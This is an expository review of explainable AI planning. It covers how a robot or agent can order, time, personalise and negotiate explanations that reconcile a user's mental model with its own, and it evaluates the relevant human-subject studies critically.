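If the agent splits an explanation into parts, the user knows only some of it for a while, and a half-corrected picture can be worse than an uncorrected one. In the Fetch example, the user lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked hand (T), moving requires a crouch (C), and tucking also makes the robot crouch (A). Explaining C right after T makes a good plan look broken, but explaining A right after T keeps it looking right. The table shows how Fetch's plan looks to the user after each update, for every order.

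| Order | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, A, C | right | right | right |
| T, C, A | right | impossible | right |
| A, T, C | too long | right | right |
| A, C, T | too long | right | right |
| C, A, T | impossible | right | right |
| C, T, A | impossible | impossible | right |

All six orders leave the user with the same accurate picture, so testing the user at the end wouldn't reveal any difference between them. Choosing a monotonic explanation doesn't solve the problem either. C and A together are monotonic, but if Fetch starts with C, then until it explains A, the user thinks the plan can't work.

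In practice, the agent should check the mental model after every update as well as at the end. For each check, it runs the usual test for a complete explanation on the updates given so far, which takes one call to the planner. Sometimes no order can pass at the first step, because the plan needs two updates before it looks right. The agent can then put both into one sentence, such as "Fetch has to crouch before it drives, and tucking its arm makes it crouch". If it can't combine them, it can at least choose an order in which the plan, once it looks right, keeps looking right after later updates.

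### Choosing the order

*Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two friends planning a shopping trip. Monica tells Amy that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. Everything she says is true, but Amy has been making a plan that the last fact ruins. The paper's hypothesis is that people replan while they listen, so a good order changes the listener's plan as little as possible at each step.

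A *progressive explanation* is a complete explanation in the order that takes the least total effort to understand. If $M_0$ is the mental model at the start and $M_i$ is the model after the $i$th update, the agent minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(M_{i-1}, M_i), \quad\text{where}\quad \rho(M, M') = \sum_j \theta_j\, \psi_j(M, M').$$

Here $\rho$ is the effort of taking in one update, the $\psi_j$ are measurable features of the change, and the weights $\theta_j$ set how much each feature counts. Some features belong to the particular task, such as where a hazard is. The others compare the best plan before the update with the best plan after it:

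- *Action distance* adds up the differences in how often each action occurs, and divides the total by the cost of the costlier plan.
- *Cost distance* is the difference in cost.
- *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of actions that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one plan into the other.

By Levenshtein distance, the order T, A, C has a distance of 1 for Fetch, because the user adds a tuck and then changes nothing. T, C, A has a distance of 3, because the user adds a tuck, adds a crouch and then removes the crouch. A, T, C also has a distance of 1, even though Fetch's plan looks too long after the first update, because the distance measures how much users have to revise their own plan. The step-by-step check tests whether the robot's plan looks right to them, so an agent could use the check to discard bad orders and the distance to choose among the rest.

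Zakershahrak and colleagues learn the weights from orders that people chose, using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from behaviour what the behaviour was aiming at. They assume that the probability of an order grows exponentially with its score, and look for the weights that make the observed orders most likely. (The definition minimises $\rho$, but the formulas for learning and search maximise it. The published weights are therefore a better guide to which features matter than to the direction in which they matter.)

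To find the best order for a new explanation, the program uses uniform-cost search, which always extends the sequence of updates with the least total effort so far. The effort of an update depends only on the models just before and after it, so when two sequences contain the same updates, the search can keep the one that takes less effort and drop the other. This reduces the number of sequences to consider, because seven updates have 5,040 possible orders but only 128 subsets.

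In the first study, in 2020, online participants played a rescuer after an earthquake. The rescuer had to help someone trapped in an office building reach the elevator by describing one change at a time, such as a fire blocking a door. The researchers trained the weights on 66 responses from five scenarios and tested them on 27 responses from three others. The program's order matched the participant's in 23 of the 27. Since the program produces one order per scenario, the participants must also have agreed with each other most of the time.

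People might mention a fire before a missing passcode regardless of its effect on the route, so the second study used only one kind of change. Any of seven places in a damaged nuclear plant could be dangerous. The researchers trained the weights on how 21 people ordered the changes. New participants then played the person inside the plant and received the warnings in the learned order, in a random order, or in order of distance from the starting point.

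| Order of warnings | Found the correct route | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The workload score comes from NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. The learned order's advantage on this score was statistically significant, but its advantage over the random order in finding the route is much less certain. Only one of the 27 people given the learned order failed, compared with about four at the random group's failure rate, and that difference could easily be chance. The researchers excluded 76 of the 163 people they recruited, for failing a check question or taking more than four minutes. People who found their warnings hard to follow were probably the most likely to run out of time, so the results may leave out some of the worst failures.

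More recent work suggests that explanations requiring more effort can sometimes be more effective. In *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks* (2025), a robot guided people through tasks and adapted its explanations to signs of their mental state, such as where they were looking. The adapted explanations tended to take more effort to process, but people made fewer errors, except on the task they rated easiest. For a simple task, one plain sentence may well work better than an explanation given in stages.

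### Choosing the moment

The agent can also explain a plan in parts as the plan is carried out. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, illustrate this with a voice assistant. Its user, Mark, has no coffee beans, an early meeting, no time to go out for lunch, and a broken car. The assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee and the car when it suggests calling a taxi, rather than listing all this when he wakes up.

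An update can wait as long as the user, knowing only what the agent has explained so far, expects the actions that the agent is taking. Let $\pi^H_{k-1}$ be the plan that the user expects after the first $k-1$ updates. The agent can delay update $k$ until just before step $t_k$ if

$$\text{Prefix}(\pi^*, t_k - 1) = \text{Prefix}(\pi^H_{k-1}, t_k - 1),$$

where $\text{Prefix}(\pi, t)$ is the first $t$ actions of plan $\pi$. Fetch's user expects it to pick up the block, move and put the block down. The first action is the same in both plans, so Fetch can pick up the block without a word. The second action differs, so Fetch has to explain T before it tucks.

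The paper develops three versions of this condition:

- The strictest requires every action so far to match, and later updates must not disturb the match. A program can guarantee this by searching backwards from the agent's model for the largest set of differences that it can safely hold back for now. That search is slow, so the researchers used a forward search that takes the smallest update that works and backtracks if a later one spoils it. The program then has to work out the whole schedule before the robot starts.
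- A looser version requires only the next action to match, on the assumption that a busy user doesn't look back.
- The last version allows for ties. After learning T, Fetch's user could just as well expect it to tuck first and then pick up the block. If the planner happens to return that plan, a program that compares only one plan would conclude that T hadn't worked. This version instead asks whether *any* optimal plan in the mental model starts with the agent's actions.

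To test for ties, the program plans twice in the mental model, once without restrictions and once with the plan forced to start with the agent's opening actions. It forces these actions by making each one produce a marker that the next one requires. If both plans cost the same, the agent can explain later. Before Fetch explains anything, the user's best plan costs 3, and so does the best plan that starts by picking up the block. The best plan that starts with picking up and tucking costs 4, so Fetch needs to explain before it tucks.

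In the 2019 study, people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supervised a simulated Mars rover through 30 actions and marked each action that looked questionable. The researchers had inserted two of the actions at random. The instructions left out several facts, such as that the rover's storage is limited and that it must calibrate its camera before taking a picture. The researchers also gave participants three spatial puzzles to make the task more demanding. They recruited 30 people for each of five conditions and kept 94 valid responses.

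| How the explanation arrived | Judged actions correctly | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 80% | 7.3 |
| Split at random over the plan | 75% | 8.8 |
| Timed so that all actions so far match | 86% | 5.3 |
| Timed so that the next action matches | 85% | 5.3 |
| Timed with ties allowed | 87% | 4.9 |

The timed explanations did significantly better than the other two on both measures, and participants reported a lower workload. The random split did worse than giving everything at once, so smaller pieces don't help by themselves. A random split can deliver an update after the action it was supposed to explain. The strictest version gave six updates in all and still did better than the five given at once, so the amount of information doesn't account for the result either.

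(Those five were supposed to be a minimally complete explanation, but they can't have been, because the version that allows ties made the plan optimal with three. The baseline seems to have required the planner to return the rover's exact plan, which is more than completeness requires.)

The study has two weaknesses. It excluded people who failed to spot the inserted actions, although spotting them was part of the scored task. Hearing a reason just before an action may also suggest to people that the action is fine, so the study doesn't show that they understood more or would remember the explanation later.

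The plan sets only the latest time for each update, which may be a bad time for the user. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a system interrupted people either in the middle of a computer task or at a natural break. Interruptions in the middle made people slower, more anxious and more prone to errors. An agent could therefore give each update at the last natural break before its deadline, as long as the plan still looks right afterwards. None of the three versions allows for the time the user needs to act on the news. For example, if taxis take an hour to arrive, Mark should hear about his car at breakfast.

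### Letting the user object

An agent that chooses the order and timing on its own relies on an estimate of what the user believes. If the estimate is wrong, the agent will learn this most quickly from the user's objections. *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) starts with a robot that knows nothing about the user's model. The robot proposes its plan, with any updates. The user accepts, points out updates they didn't need, explains why the plan wouldn't work, or offers a shorter plan.

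In their example, block *a* is on block *b*, and the goal is to have *b* on *a*. The robot's four-action plan starts by taking *a* off *b*.

1. The user offers a plan with one action, stacking *b* on *a*.
2. The robot works out why this plan fails in its own model, and explains that it has to be holding *b* first.
3. The user now suggests picking up *b* and then stacking it.
4. The robot explains that it can't pick up *b* while something is on top of it, and the user agrees to the robot's plan.

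Each suggestion shows the robot which precondition to explain next. But the user and the robot can agree on a plan even if their models still differ. Here, the user still has a wrong belief about unstacking, which never came up because it made no difference to this problem. Dung and Son give a second problem in which it would make a difference.

In the tests, a program played the user, and the two sides always agreed within seven rounds. A real conversation could go worse, because the simulated user ignores earlier proposals and judges each new one against its original beliefs. Suppose Fetch's user offers the three-action plan and Fetch proposes C. The simulated user replies that Fetch's plan now fails for lack of a crouch. The robot tries shorter proposals first, so it can next propose T alone, which the simulated user accepts. A person would remember C as well as T, so Fetch's plan would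 look impossible to them just as the robot concluded that they had agreed. To avoid this, the robot has to add everything it has told the user to its estimate of the user's beliefs, including proposals that didn't work.

In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) let the user argue more freely. The user opens with a question, and the agent supports its decision with an argument. Each can then refute the other, and the user can ask more questions. The dialogue ends when the user indicates that they understand, even if they don't agree. It must end eventually because neither side can repeat a move and both have a finite number of arguments. The paper also proves that every finished dialogue succeeds, but the proof assumes that the user adopts whichever of the agent's arguments are needed.

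In the paper's study, 97 people tried to find out why Roomie, a fictional cleaning robot, was offline. One group got a single explanation that a program computed from an assumed mental model. The other could choose up to four follow-up questions. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions.

| Group | People | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
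| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The gap is enormous, but we can learn little from it about dialogue itself. Each test question had four options, so guessing would have scored 1 on average, and the first group scored much lower. The test covered four faults, including an expired licence and a low battery, while the single explanation only had to account for the lost connection. People who asked more questions received more of the answers. A fairer comparison would give the first group the same facts in one message. The study does show what happens when an agent assumes too much about a user who can't reply.

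An agent can also use objections to revise its probabilities for what the user believes. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* gives a rule for this. If the user thinks that argument $A$ is true with probability $p(A)$, the new probability of each candidate model $m$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(m) = \begin{cases} p(A)\, P_{\text{old}}(m \mid A) & \text{if } A \text{ holds in } m,\\ (1 - p(A))\, P_{\text{old}}(m \mid \neg A) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

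The models in which the argument holds share a total probability of $p(A)$, in the same proportions as before. In the earlier example, Fetch started with probabilities of 0.1 for a user who knows neither T nor C, 0.4 for only T, 0.1 for only C and 0.4 for both. Suppose the user then objects, with 90% confidence, that the robot also has to crouch. The four probabilities become 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.72. The chance that T alone would explain the plan drops from 0.5 to 0.1, while the chance that A (tucking lowers the torso) would explain it rises from 0.9 to 0.98, so A is clearly the fact to explain next.

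The full method, Persona, also learns two numbers for each user to correct for the way people distort probabilities. The researchers tested it with 184 people who argued with a chatbot about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. After each round, participants ranked four possible views of the venue, and Persona tried to predict the ranking. It did significantly better than two earlier methods in almost every round. The personal correction added less. It helped significantly in rounds two to four but not in round five, and made no significant difference to estimates of how far people believed each argument. The test conditions also made prediction easier, since participants picked their objections from a menu and rated their confidence in the chatbot's arguments, while someone watching a robot is more likely just to ask why it is doing something.

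Users may also fail to object because they mistakenly think they have understood. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes two remedies. The robot starts a conversation when a person does something it didn't expect, and after each explanation it asks the person to restate the point. Restating applies the step-by-step check to the actual user instead of the estimate, but people would soon tire of restating every explanation. The paper outlines a dinner-party experiment but reports no results.

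### A wheelchair robot that users can correct

The wheelchair-mounted robot that Besch and colleagues described in January 2026 waits for the user to ask before it explains. The user controls the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers to complete actions it considers possible, such as grasping a cup. When it doesn't offer an action the user expected, the user can ask why, aloud and in their own words.

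The question is evidence of what the user believes. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" apparently thinks that there is such a cup and that the robot could grasp it. The system uses a language model to pick out the action and the object from the question and compare them with the robot's records in four steps, stopping at the first step that accounts for the question. It never builds a full model of the user's beliefs.

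| Step | What the system checks | Example of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the robot know this kind of object? | It doesn't know what a pineapple is. |
| 2 | Is the action possible after all? | It can grasp the apple now. |
| 3 | Has the robot detected such an object here? | It hasn't detected a purple mug. |
| 4 | Is the action missing a precondition? | It can't pour, because it isn't holding a container. |

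If step 4 finds no missing precondition, the system concludes that the robot has never learned the action, such as cutting an apple.

The user can accept the explanation or overrule it, as they would when the robot wrongly believed the drawer was open. If they insist that an object is there, a model that handles images and text searches the camera image for it, then suggests where to move the wheelchair. If moving doesn't help, the system adds the object to its records, and the user steers the gripper to the object to show where it is. Users can't teach the robot new kinds of object or new actions. Adding those usually takes an expert.

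The user's account of the current state of the world therefore overrides the robot's. That's sensible when the robot's camera has missed a cup, but riskier when the user is wrong. If Fetch worked this way, a user who wrongly insisted that its arm was already tucked could cause it to drive with the arm out.

Besch and colleagues first tried the system on the real robot, in two sequences with a thermos, a mug, an apple and two toys unknown to the robot. They asked the questions themselves, and the robot answered all of them correctly. After two corrections, it offered the grasps it had been blocking and completed them.

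They then ran 40 test cases three times each on a digital copy of the robot. Each case contained a photo, the robot's records and a user's question. The system was right every time when the robot had failed to detect an object, 79% of the time when a precondition was missing, and 78% of the time when it had to suggest how to recover. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers both graded them, and their grades agreed closely. The same model did considerably worse on every task when it had only the photo and general background, so much of the system's accuracy depended on the robot's records.

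Many of the errors about preconditions came from misread names. The records listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the language model sometimes took it for an Ikea bag. With a short dictionary of such names, accuracy rose from 79% to 92%. The model also had trouble with spatial reasoning when suggesting where to move the wheelchair. It was a small model from mid-2025 that ran on a workstation beside the robot, and a current one would probably do better at both. The tests measured only whether the answers were correct. Nobody with a motor impairment has yet used the system in a study, so it isn't known whether its explanations make sense to the people it is for.

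## Taking the user's preferences into account

Fetch's two minimally monotonic explanations are equally short. Both include A (tucking also makes the robot crouch), but one adds T (moving requires a tucked hand) and the other adds C (moving requires a crouch). *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a version of the 2020 survey of the field, calls for research on how to choose between such explanations. One approach is to find out which corrections people prefer.

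### Giving each kind of update a cost

The agent can give each kind of update its own cost and look for the complete explanation with the lowest total. If $c(u)$ is the cost of update $u$, it chooses

$$\arg\min_{\mathcal{E} \subseteq D} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{E}} c(u) \ \text{ such that } \mathcal{E} \text{ is complete}.$$

The A* search for minimally complete explanations now takes from its queue the model with the lowest total cost, instead of the one with the fewest edits. If every cost is positive, the first model to pass the test gives the lowest-cost explanation. The test stays the same, so a preference can't make the agent leave out a fact needed for its plan to look optimal in the mental model. The search for monotonic explanations can be adapted by withholding the set of differences with the highest total cost instead of the largest set.

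Setting costs by kind of update doesn't break the tie between Fetch's two explanations. T and C are both preconditions of moving, and A is in both explanations, so the totals are equal whatever the costs. The agent would need a cost for each individual fact, or another criterion, such as the earlier preference for T and A because they show that Fetch has to tuck.

### Effects or preconditions

In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) studied whether people consider model differences equally important when the theory treats them as equivalent. The results suggest that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions.

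Suppose a user knows why Fetch tucks its arm but thinks Fetch could save time by throwing the block to its destination. Fetch could correct a precondition by explaining that throwing requires a faster arm than it has, or correct an effect by explaining that a thrown block wouldn't end up in the right place. Either correction rules out the throw. If the finding holds here, Fetch should correct the effect.

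This report is two pages long, and its conclusion is cautious. It also gives only the direction of the preference, which is enough to break a tie between one effect and one precondition. To compare one precondition with two effects, the agent needs to know how strong the preference is.

### Measuring the costs

Tang and colleagues estimated costs for the four kinds of edit in their probabilistic framework. They recruited 128 people online and kept 100 after checks for attention and coherence. The participants read about an AI agent that decides whether a warehouse should deliver goods. From each pair of explanations, they chose the one they felt better clarified the agent's reasoning.

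The researchers turned these choices into costs with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank things from pairwise contests. It gives each kind of update a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that people choose $i$ over $j$ with probability $e^{\beta_i}/(e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j})$. Tang and colleagues set the cost to $c_i = e^{-\beta_i}$, so more popular updates cost less. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is then

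$$\frac{c_j}{c_i + c_j}.$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to translate the costs back into choices.

| Update | Cost | How often people would choose it over deleting a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fact | 0.87 | 57% |
| Change a probability | 0.98 | 54% |
| Add a rule | 1.02 | 53% |
| Delete a rule | 1.15 | – |

These costs can break ties, as in a variation on the wet-ground example. The user thinks that the ground gets wet only if it rains while the drain is blocked, and gives rain and a blocked drain a probability of 0.3 each. The agent gives each 0.7, and also knows about a sprinkler that is probably on. It can correct both probabilities, or it can add the fact about the sprinkler and the rule that the sprinkler wets the ground. Both explanations have two updates, but changing two probabilities costs 0.98 + 0.98 = 1.96, while adding a fact and a rule costs 0.87 + 1.02 =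 1.89, so the agent tells the user about the sprinkler.

A difference of 0.07 is a very weak reason to choose one explanation over another. If the formula also applied to whole explanations, people would choose the sprinkler about 51% of the time.

Tang and colleagues give no error margins for the costs, but a rough calculation shows how uncertain such numbers can be. Suppose each of the 100 participants had chosen once between adding a fact and deleting a rule. If they had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 57 to 43 would occur about one time in five. The costs imply a 51 to 49 split between changing a probability and adding a rule, and distinguishing that from an even split would take almost 10,000 choices.

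The costs also rest on two assumptions. The first is that a clearer explanation takes less effort to understand. Tang and colleagues define an explanation's cost as that effort, but they asked people which explanation was clearer, and a clearer explanation can still take more effort. The second is that costs can be added together, as the search does, which treats a fact and a rule as no easier to understand together than separately. A fact about a sprinkler and a rule about what sprinklers do surely make each other easier to understand.

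For short explanations, these costs can do little harm because they only break ties. Four added facts cost 3.48, slightly more than three deleted rules at 3.45, so a longer explanation can't beat one with three updates or fewer. With four updates it can. Five added facts cost 4.34 and four deleted rules cost 4.60, so the agent might make an explanation longer because of a preference that could be noise. (Longer isn't always worse, since when Chakraborti and colleagues let people explain freely, most gave every difference.)

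The two studies also seem to conflict. Zahedi and colleagues found that people preferred explanations about effects. Tang and colleagues would class an effect such as "tucking lowers the torso" as a rule, and they found that people slightly preferred facts to rules. Both results could be right because the tasks were different, but then a designer can't use preference weights from one task in another.

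### Fitting the explanation to one person

An average cost near 1 could mean that nobody minds which kind of update they hear, or that half of the people like rules and the other half strongly dislike them. In the second case, the agent should treat the two groups differently.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) found that users generally preferred explanations generated by causal reasoning to ones generated by simpler heuristics. Several clustering methods showed no significant connection between demographics and the types of explanation people preferred, so an agent may not be able to guess a user's preferences from their age or occupation.

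The agent could instead learn each user's preferences from that user's choices, but this would be slow. Detecting a preference as mild as 57 to 43 in one person takes about 200 choices. This approach is therefore practical only if individual preferences are much stronger than the average across users.

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), in *PLEASE*, avoid this problem by using two things that a user could simply tell the agent: which terms they know, and how long an explanation may be. For example, suppose a delivery robot has to explain why it will stop to recharge. Its full explanation has four statements:

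- The parcel is heavy.
- It is cold outside.
- When it is cold outside, the battery's internal resistance rises.
- When the parcel is heavy and the internal resistance is high, the robot has to recharge.

The user has never heard of internal resistance and wants at most three statements. The program removes the unfamiliar term by *forgetting* it, a logical operation that joins the statements that contain it. The last two statements become "when the parcel is heavy and it is cold outside, the robot has to recharge". Deleting the term would have left "when the parcel is heavy, the robot has to recharge", which is false on a warm day.

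The full method works like this:

1. An ordinary model reconciliation program finds an explanation.
2. The method tries forgetting different sets of terms. It never forgets terms that the user knows or terms in the conclusion.
3. It returns the first version that is short enough.
4. If no version is short enough, it goes back for another explanation.

The method forgets terms to save space. If the user had allowed four statements, the original explanation would have fitted, internal resistance included.

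In the tests on planning problems, the limit was usually 80% of the original length. The program shortened one BlocksWorld explanation from 54 statements to 43 and one Logistics explanation from 12 to 10. Nearly all the running time went into finding the original explanations.

Vasileiou and Yeoh also ran a study with 120 people who supervised an imaginary robot on a grid. The robot sent some data to their station without being asked, then explained why. The researchers replaced some terms in the explanation with random Greek letters and told each participant what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half the participants received an explanation that used only the terms they knew, and the other half received the standard explanation. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

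| Letters explained | "Helped me understand": personalised | Standard | "Confident in my understanding": personalised | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.90 | 2.65 | 4.15 | 2.30 |
| Two | 4.45 | 2.60 | 4.30 | 2.65 |
| Three | 3.60 | 2.70 | 3.45 | 2.75 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in confidence with three letters. However, the study mostly shows that people dislike explanations containing meaningless symbols. It also only asked participants whether they felt they understood, and didn't test their understanding.

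Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest that personalising explanations may help less as users learn more terms. That would make sense if people who knew more of its terms found the standard explanation clearer, but its ratings for helping people understand hardly changed. The gap between the two explanations narrowed because ratings of the personalised one fell. With 20 people in each group, this could be chance.

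Persona, the system in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, does learn from the individual user, but it learns how they express confidence. Two people who both rate their confidence in an argument at 0.6 may not believe it equally strongly. Persona gives each user two numbers: $s$, the confidence they report when they think an argument is as likely true as false, and $r$, how much they distort other probabilities. If the reported confidence $\sigma$ is above $s$, the probability behind it is

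$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma - s}{1 - s}\right)^{1/r}.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1.5$, a reported 0.6 becomes 0.67. The program tries 72 combinations of $s$ and $r$ and keeps the one that best reproduces the user's rankings of different views so far. Predictions for the fourth round of conversation were significantly better when based on three earlier rounds than on one or two.

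This improves the agent's estimate of what the user believes, but not of which explanation the user would prefer. None of these methods learns an individual user's update costs and uses them in the search.

### Do people do better with the explanations they prefer?

All of this assumes that an explanation people like is a good one. Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with a driving simulator in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. Participants directed a self-driving car through a city with roadblocks, and at each intersection an assistant recommended a turn and explained why. About 30% of the time the advice was wrong, and the explanation then contained a clue to the error, such as a mention of the weather, which the researchers had trained participants to look for.

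The explanations came in three forms: a sentence, a picture with the important regions highlighted, or a decision tree, which is a diagram of yes-or-no tests. In the first study, 30 people used all three. They clearly preferred sentences, and they followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures. Decision trees were the least popular and the slowest to read, but people were less likely to make several mistakes in a row with them. People didn't do especially well with the form they liked best.

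The second study, with 60 people, tested an assistant that adapted to each user. After every intersection, the user said whether they would like to see that form of explanation again, and the assistant recorded whether they had taken the best turn. For each form $i$, it calculated a score

$$v_i = -\frac{1}{m} \cdot x_i^- \cdot \frac{x_i}{x_i^+},$$

where $x_i$ is how often the user has seen the form, $x_i^-$ and $x_i^+$ count the bad and good results, and $m$ is the number of forms with at least one bad result. It then chose each form with a probability proportional to $e^{v_i}$. Using the user's feedback as the results gives one set of probabilities, $d_P$, and using their turns gives another, $d_T$. The assistant mixed the two:

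$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1 - \lambda)\, d_T.$$

A neural network predicted which way the user would turn. If it assigned a 90% probability to the best turn, $\lambda$ was 0.9 and the assistant mostly followed the user's preferences. If it assigned a 90% probability to a particular wrong turn, $\lambda$ was 0.1 and the assistant mostly chose the form that had helped the user avoid mistakes.

For example, suppose a user has seen each form ten times. They disliked one sentence, two pictures and six trees, but took two wrong turns with sentences, five with pictures and one with trees. The assistant would show this user a tree 6% of the time when they seemed likely to turn the right way, and 54% when they seemed likely to make a mistake.

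Each participant used this balanced assistant and one of four alternatives. The assistant that considered only preferences got more positive feedback during the task, but people followed significantly more wrong advice with it than with the balanced assistant and took more unnecessary steps. When asked afterwards, they also tended to say that the balanced assistant had respected their preferences better. People seem to have judged how well an assistant respected their preferences partly by how well the task went.

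The balanced assistant did not differ significantly from one that considered only performance or from one that always used sentences. Silva and colleagues conclude that balancing is no worse than using the form already known to work best, but each comparison had only about 15 people on average, too few to support that conclusion. A designer who already knows that one form works well for almost everyone may not need the more complicated system.

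The balanced assistant also needed to know the best turn, even when its own advice was wrong, to count mistakes and set $\lambda$. A real assistant would often lack this information, and one that had it could simply recommend the best turn.

Silva and colleagues varied only the form of the explanation, whereas model reconciliation chooses its content. The completeness test offers some protection here, because users' preferences only decide between explanations that have already passed it. A system that learns purely from users' reactions has no such test, so it could learn to give whatever explanations people find convincing, whether or not they are complete.

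In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who judged news articles with help from a language model tended to side with its explanations, and they became more confident even when its answer differed from the reference label. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) raise the concern that personalised explanations may help people understand but may also steer what they decide. One planned use of Persona's models of users is to generate "more persuasive arguments". A safer measure of success would be whether users can tell when the agent is wrong.

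### When the user wants a different plan

A preference about explanations is different from a preference about what the agent should do. Suppose a user knows T, C and A, and agrees that Fetch's plan is the most efficient way to move the block, but doesn't want Fetch to tuck its arm because the arm would swing past a shelf of glasses. The user has no false belief for Fetch to correct, so repeating T more clearly won't help.

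The formal model includes goals and costs, so it is easy to confuse a user's beliefs about them with the user's preferences. If the user thinks that Fetch counts a tuck as free when it costs 1, Fetch can correct them, because that is a belief about Fetch. If the user thinks that Fetch *should* treat a tuck near glass as very costly, no fact about Fetch's current costs shows that they are wrong. Similarly, in Kraske and colleagues' example of the repair company, perhaps the algorithm's weights should change rather than the user's view.

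An agent can try to tell the two cases apart by asking whether the user thinks another plan would work better or just doesn't like this one. If the user accepts every relevant fact and still objects, more model updates won't resolve the objection.

Explanations can still help the user decide what they want by showing which wishes conflict. Fetch can explain that it can't deliver the block without tucking its arm, so the user has to give up the delivery, let Fetch tuck its arm, or move the glasses. With more wishes, a planner can look for the smallest groups of wishes that no plan can satisfy together. If any two of the user's three wishes are possible together but all three are not, the agent can explain the conflict, but the user has to choose which wish to drop. The June 2026 programme of *HAXP* (2026), an ICAPS workshop on explainable planning, includes a paper by Schmalz, Groß and colleagues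 on using such explanations in iterative planning, where the user revises their wishes after seeing what each plan can achieve.

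## Explaining the plan or changing it

When a plan looks wrong to the user, the agent can change the plan instead of explaining it. It can follow the plan the user expects, even if that plan is worse, or choose a slightly worse plan that takes less explaining. The user may also be right, in which case the agent should correct its own model.

### Doing what the user expects

An *explicable plan* reaches the goal in the agent's model and is optimal, or nearly so, in the mental model:

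$$C(\pi, M^R_h) \approx C^*_{M^R_h}.$$

An agent that follows the plan the user expects has little or nothing to explain, but that plan may be much less efficient. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a Mars rover watched by a Martian. A software update has let the rover carry several samples at once, but the Martian knows only the older, more cautious version. It also thinks the rover must send soil and rock data from a place before photographing anything there, when the rover can simply drive up and take the picture. To avoid surprising the Martian, the rover would first have to collect a soil sample, send the data, empty its store, and do the same with a rock. Explaining the shorter plan could take six updates to the Martian's picture of the rover.

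Sometimes no explicable plan exists. Fetch's user can see a plan that costs 3, but every plan that Fetch can carry out costs at least 4. Fetch has to either explain something or look inefficient.

### Weighing updates against plan cost

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore look for a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ together. The plan has to reach the goal in the agent's model and be optimal in the mental model after the updates. Among all the pairs that qualify, the agent chooses the one that minimises

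$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\bigl|C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R}\bigr|.$$

The agent chooses a plan and a set of updates to the user's model that minimize the number of updates plus $\alpha$ times the plan's extra cost compared with the best plan in the agent's model. The weight $\alpha$ is the number of updates the agent would give to save one unit of plan cost, so a higher $\alpha$ leads to more explaining and less costly plans.

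Suppose a robot has to cross a damaged building. Collapsed walls have opened three shortcuts that the commander doesn't know about. The fastest route uses all three, so the robot would have to report three updates. A route through just one of them takes a minute longer and needs one update. The corridor the commander expects the robot to use takes four minutes longer and needs no updates.

| Route | Extra minutes | Updates | Total if α = 0.2 | Total if α = 1 | Total if α = 5 |
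|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three shortcuts | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One shortcut | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Usual corridor | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 20 |

The robot chooses the option with the lowest total. If a minute is worth 0.2 updates, it takes the usual corridor and says nothing. If a minute is worth one update, it takes one shortcut and explains it, and if a minute is worth five, it explains all three. The choice changes at $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\alpha = 2$.

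These totals are for a single trip. If the robot takes the usual corridor, the commander's map stays uncorrected and the robot loses four minutes every time. If it explains a shortcut and the commander remembers it, it only has to explain it once. With $\alpha = 0.2$, explaining one shortcut is already best if the robot will make the trip twice, and explaining all three is best if it will make more than ten trips.

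According to the paper, the agent will always choose its own best plan if $\alpha$ equals the total number of model differences. Apart from ties, this is true when costs are whole numbers, but it can fail when another plan is only slightly worse than the best. If the usual corridor took half a minute longer than the fastest route, its total at $\alpha = 3$ would be 1.5, lower than the fastest route's 3, so the agent would choose the corridor.

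### Searching for the plan and the explanation together

The search program, MEGA, starts from the mental model and makes one edit at a time, like the search for a minimally complete explanation (MCE), but it has no fixed plan to justify. In each model it reaches, it finds the optimal plans, picks the one that costs the agent least, and works out the total. It stops at the first model in which one of the agent's own optimal plans is also optimal. Searching further can't find a lower total, because every later model needs at least as many updates and no plan can have an extra cost below zero.

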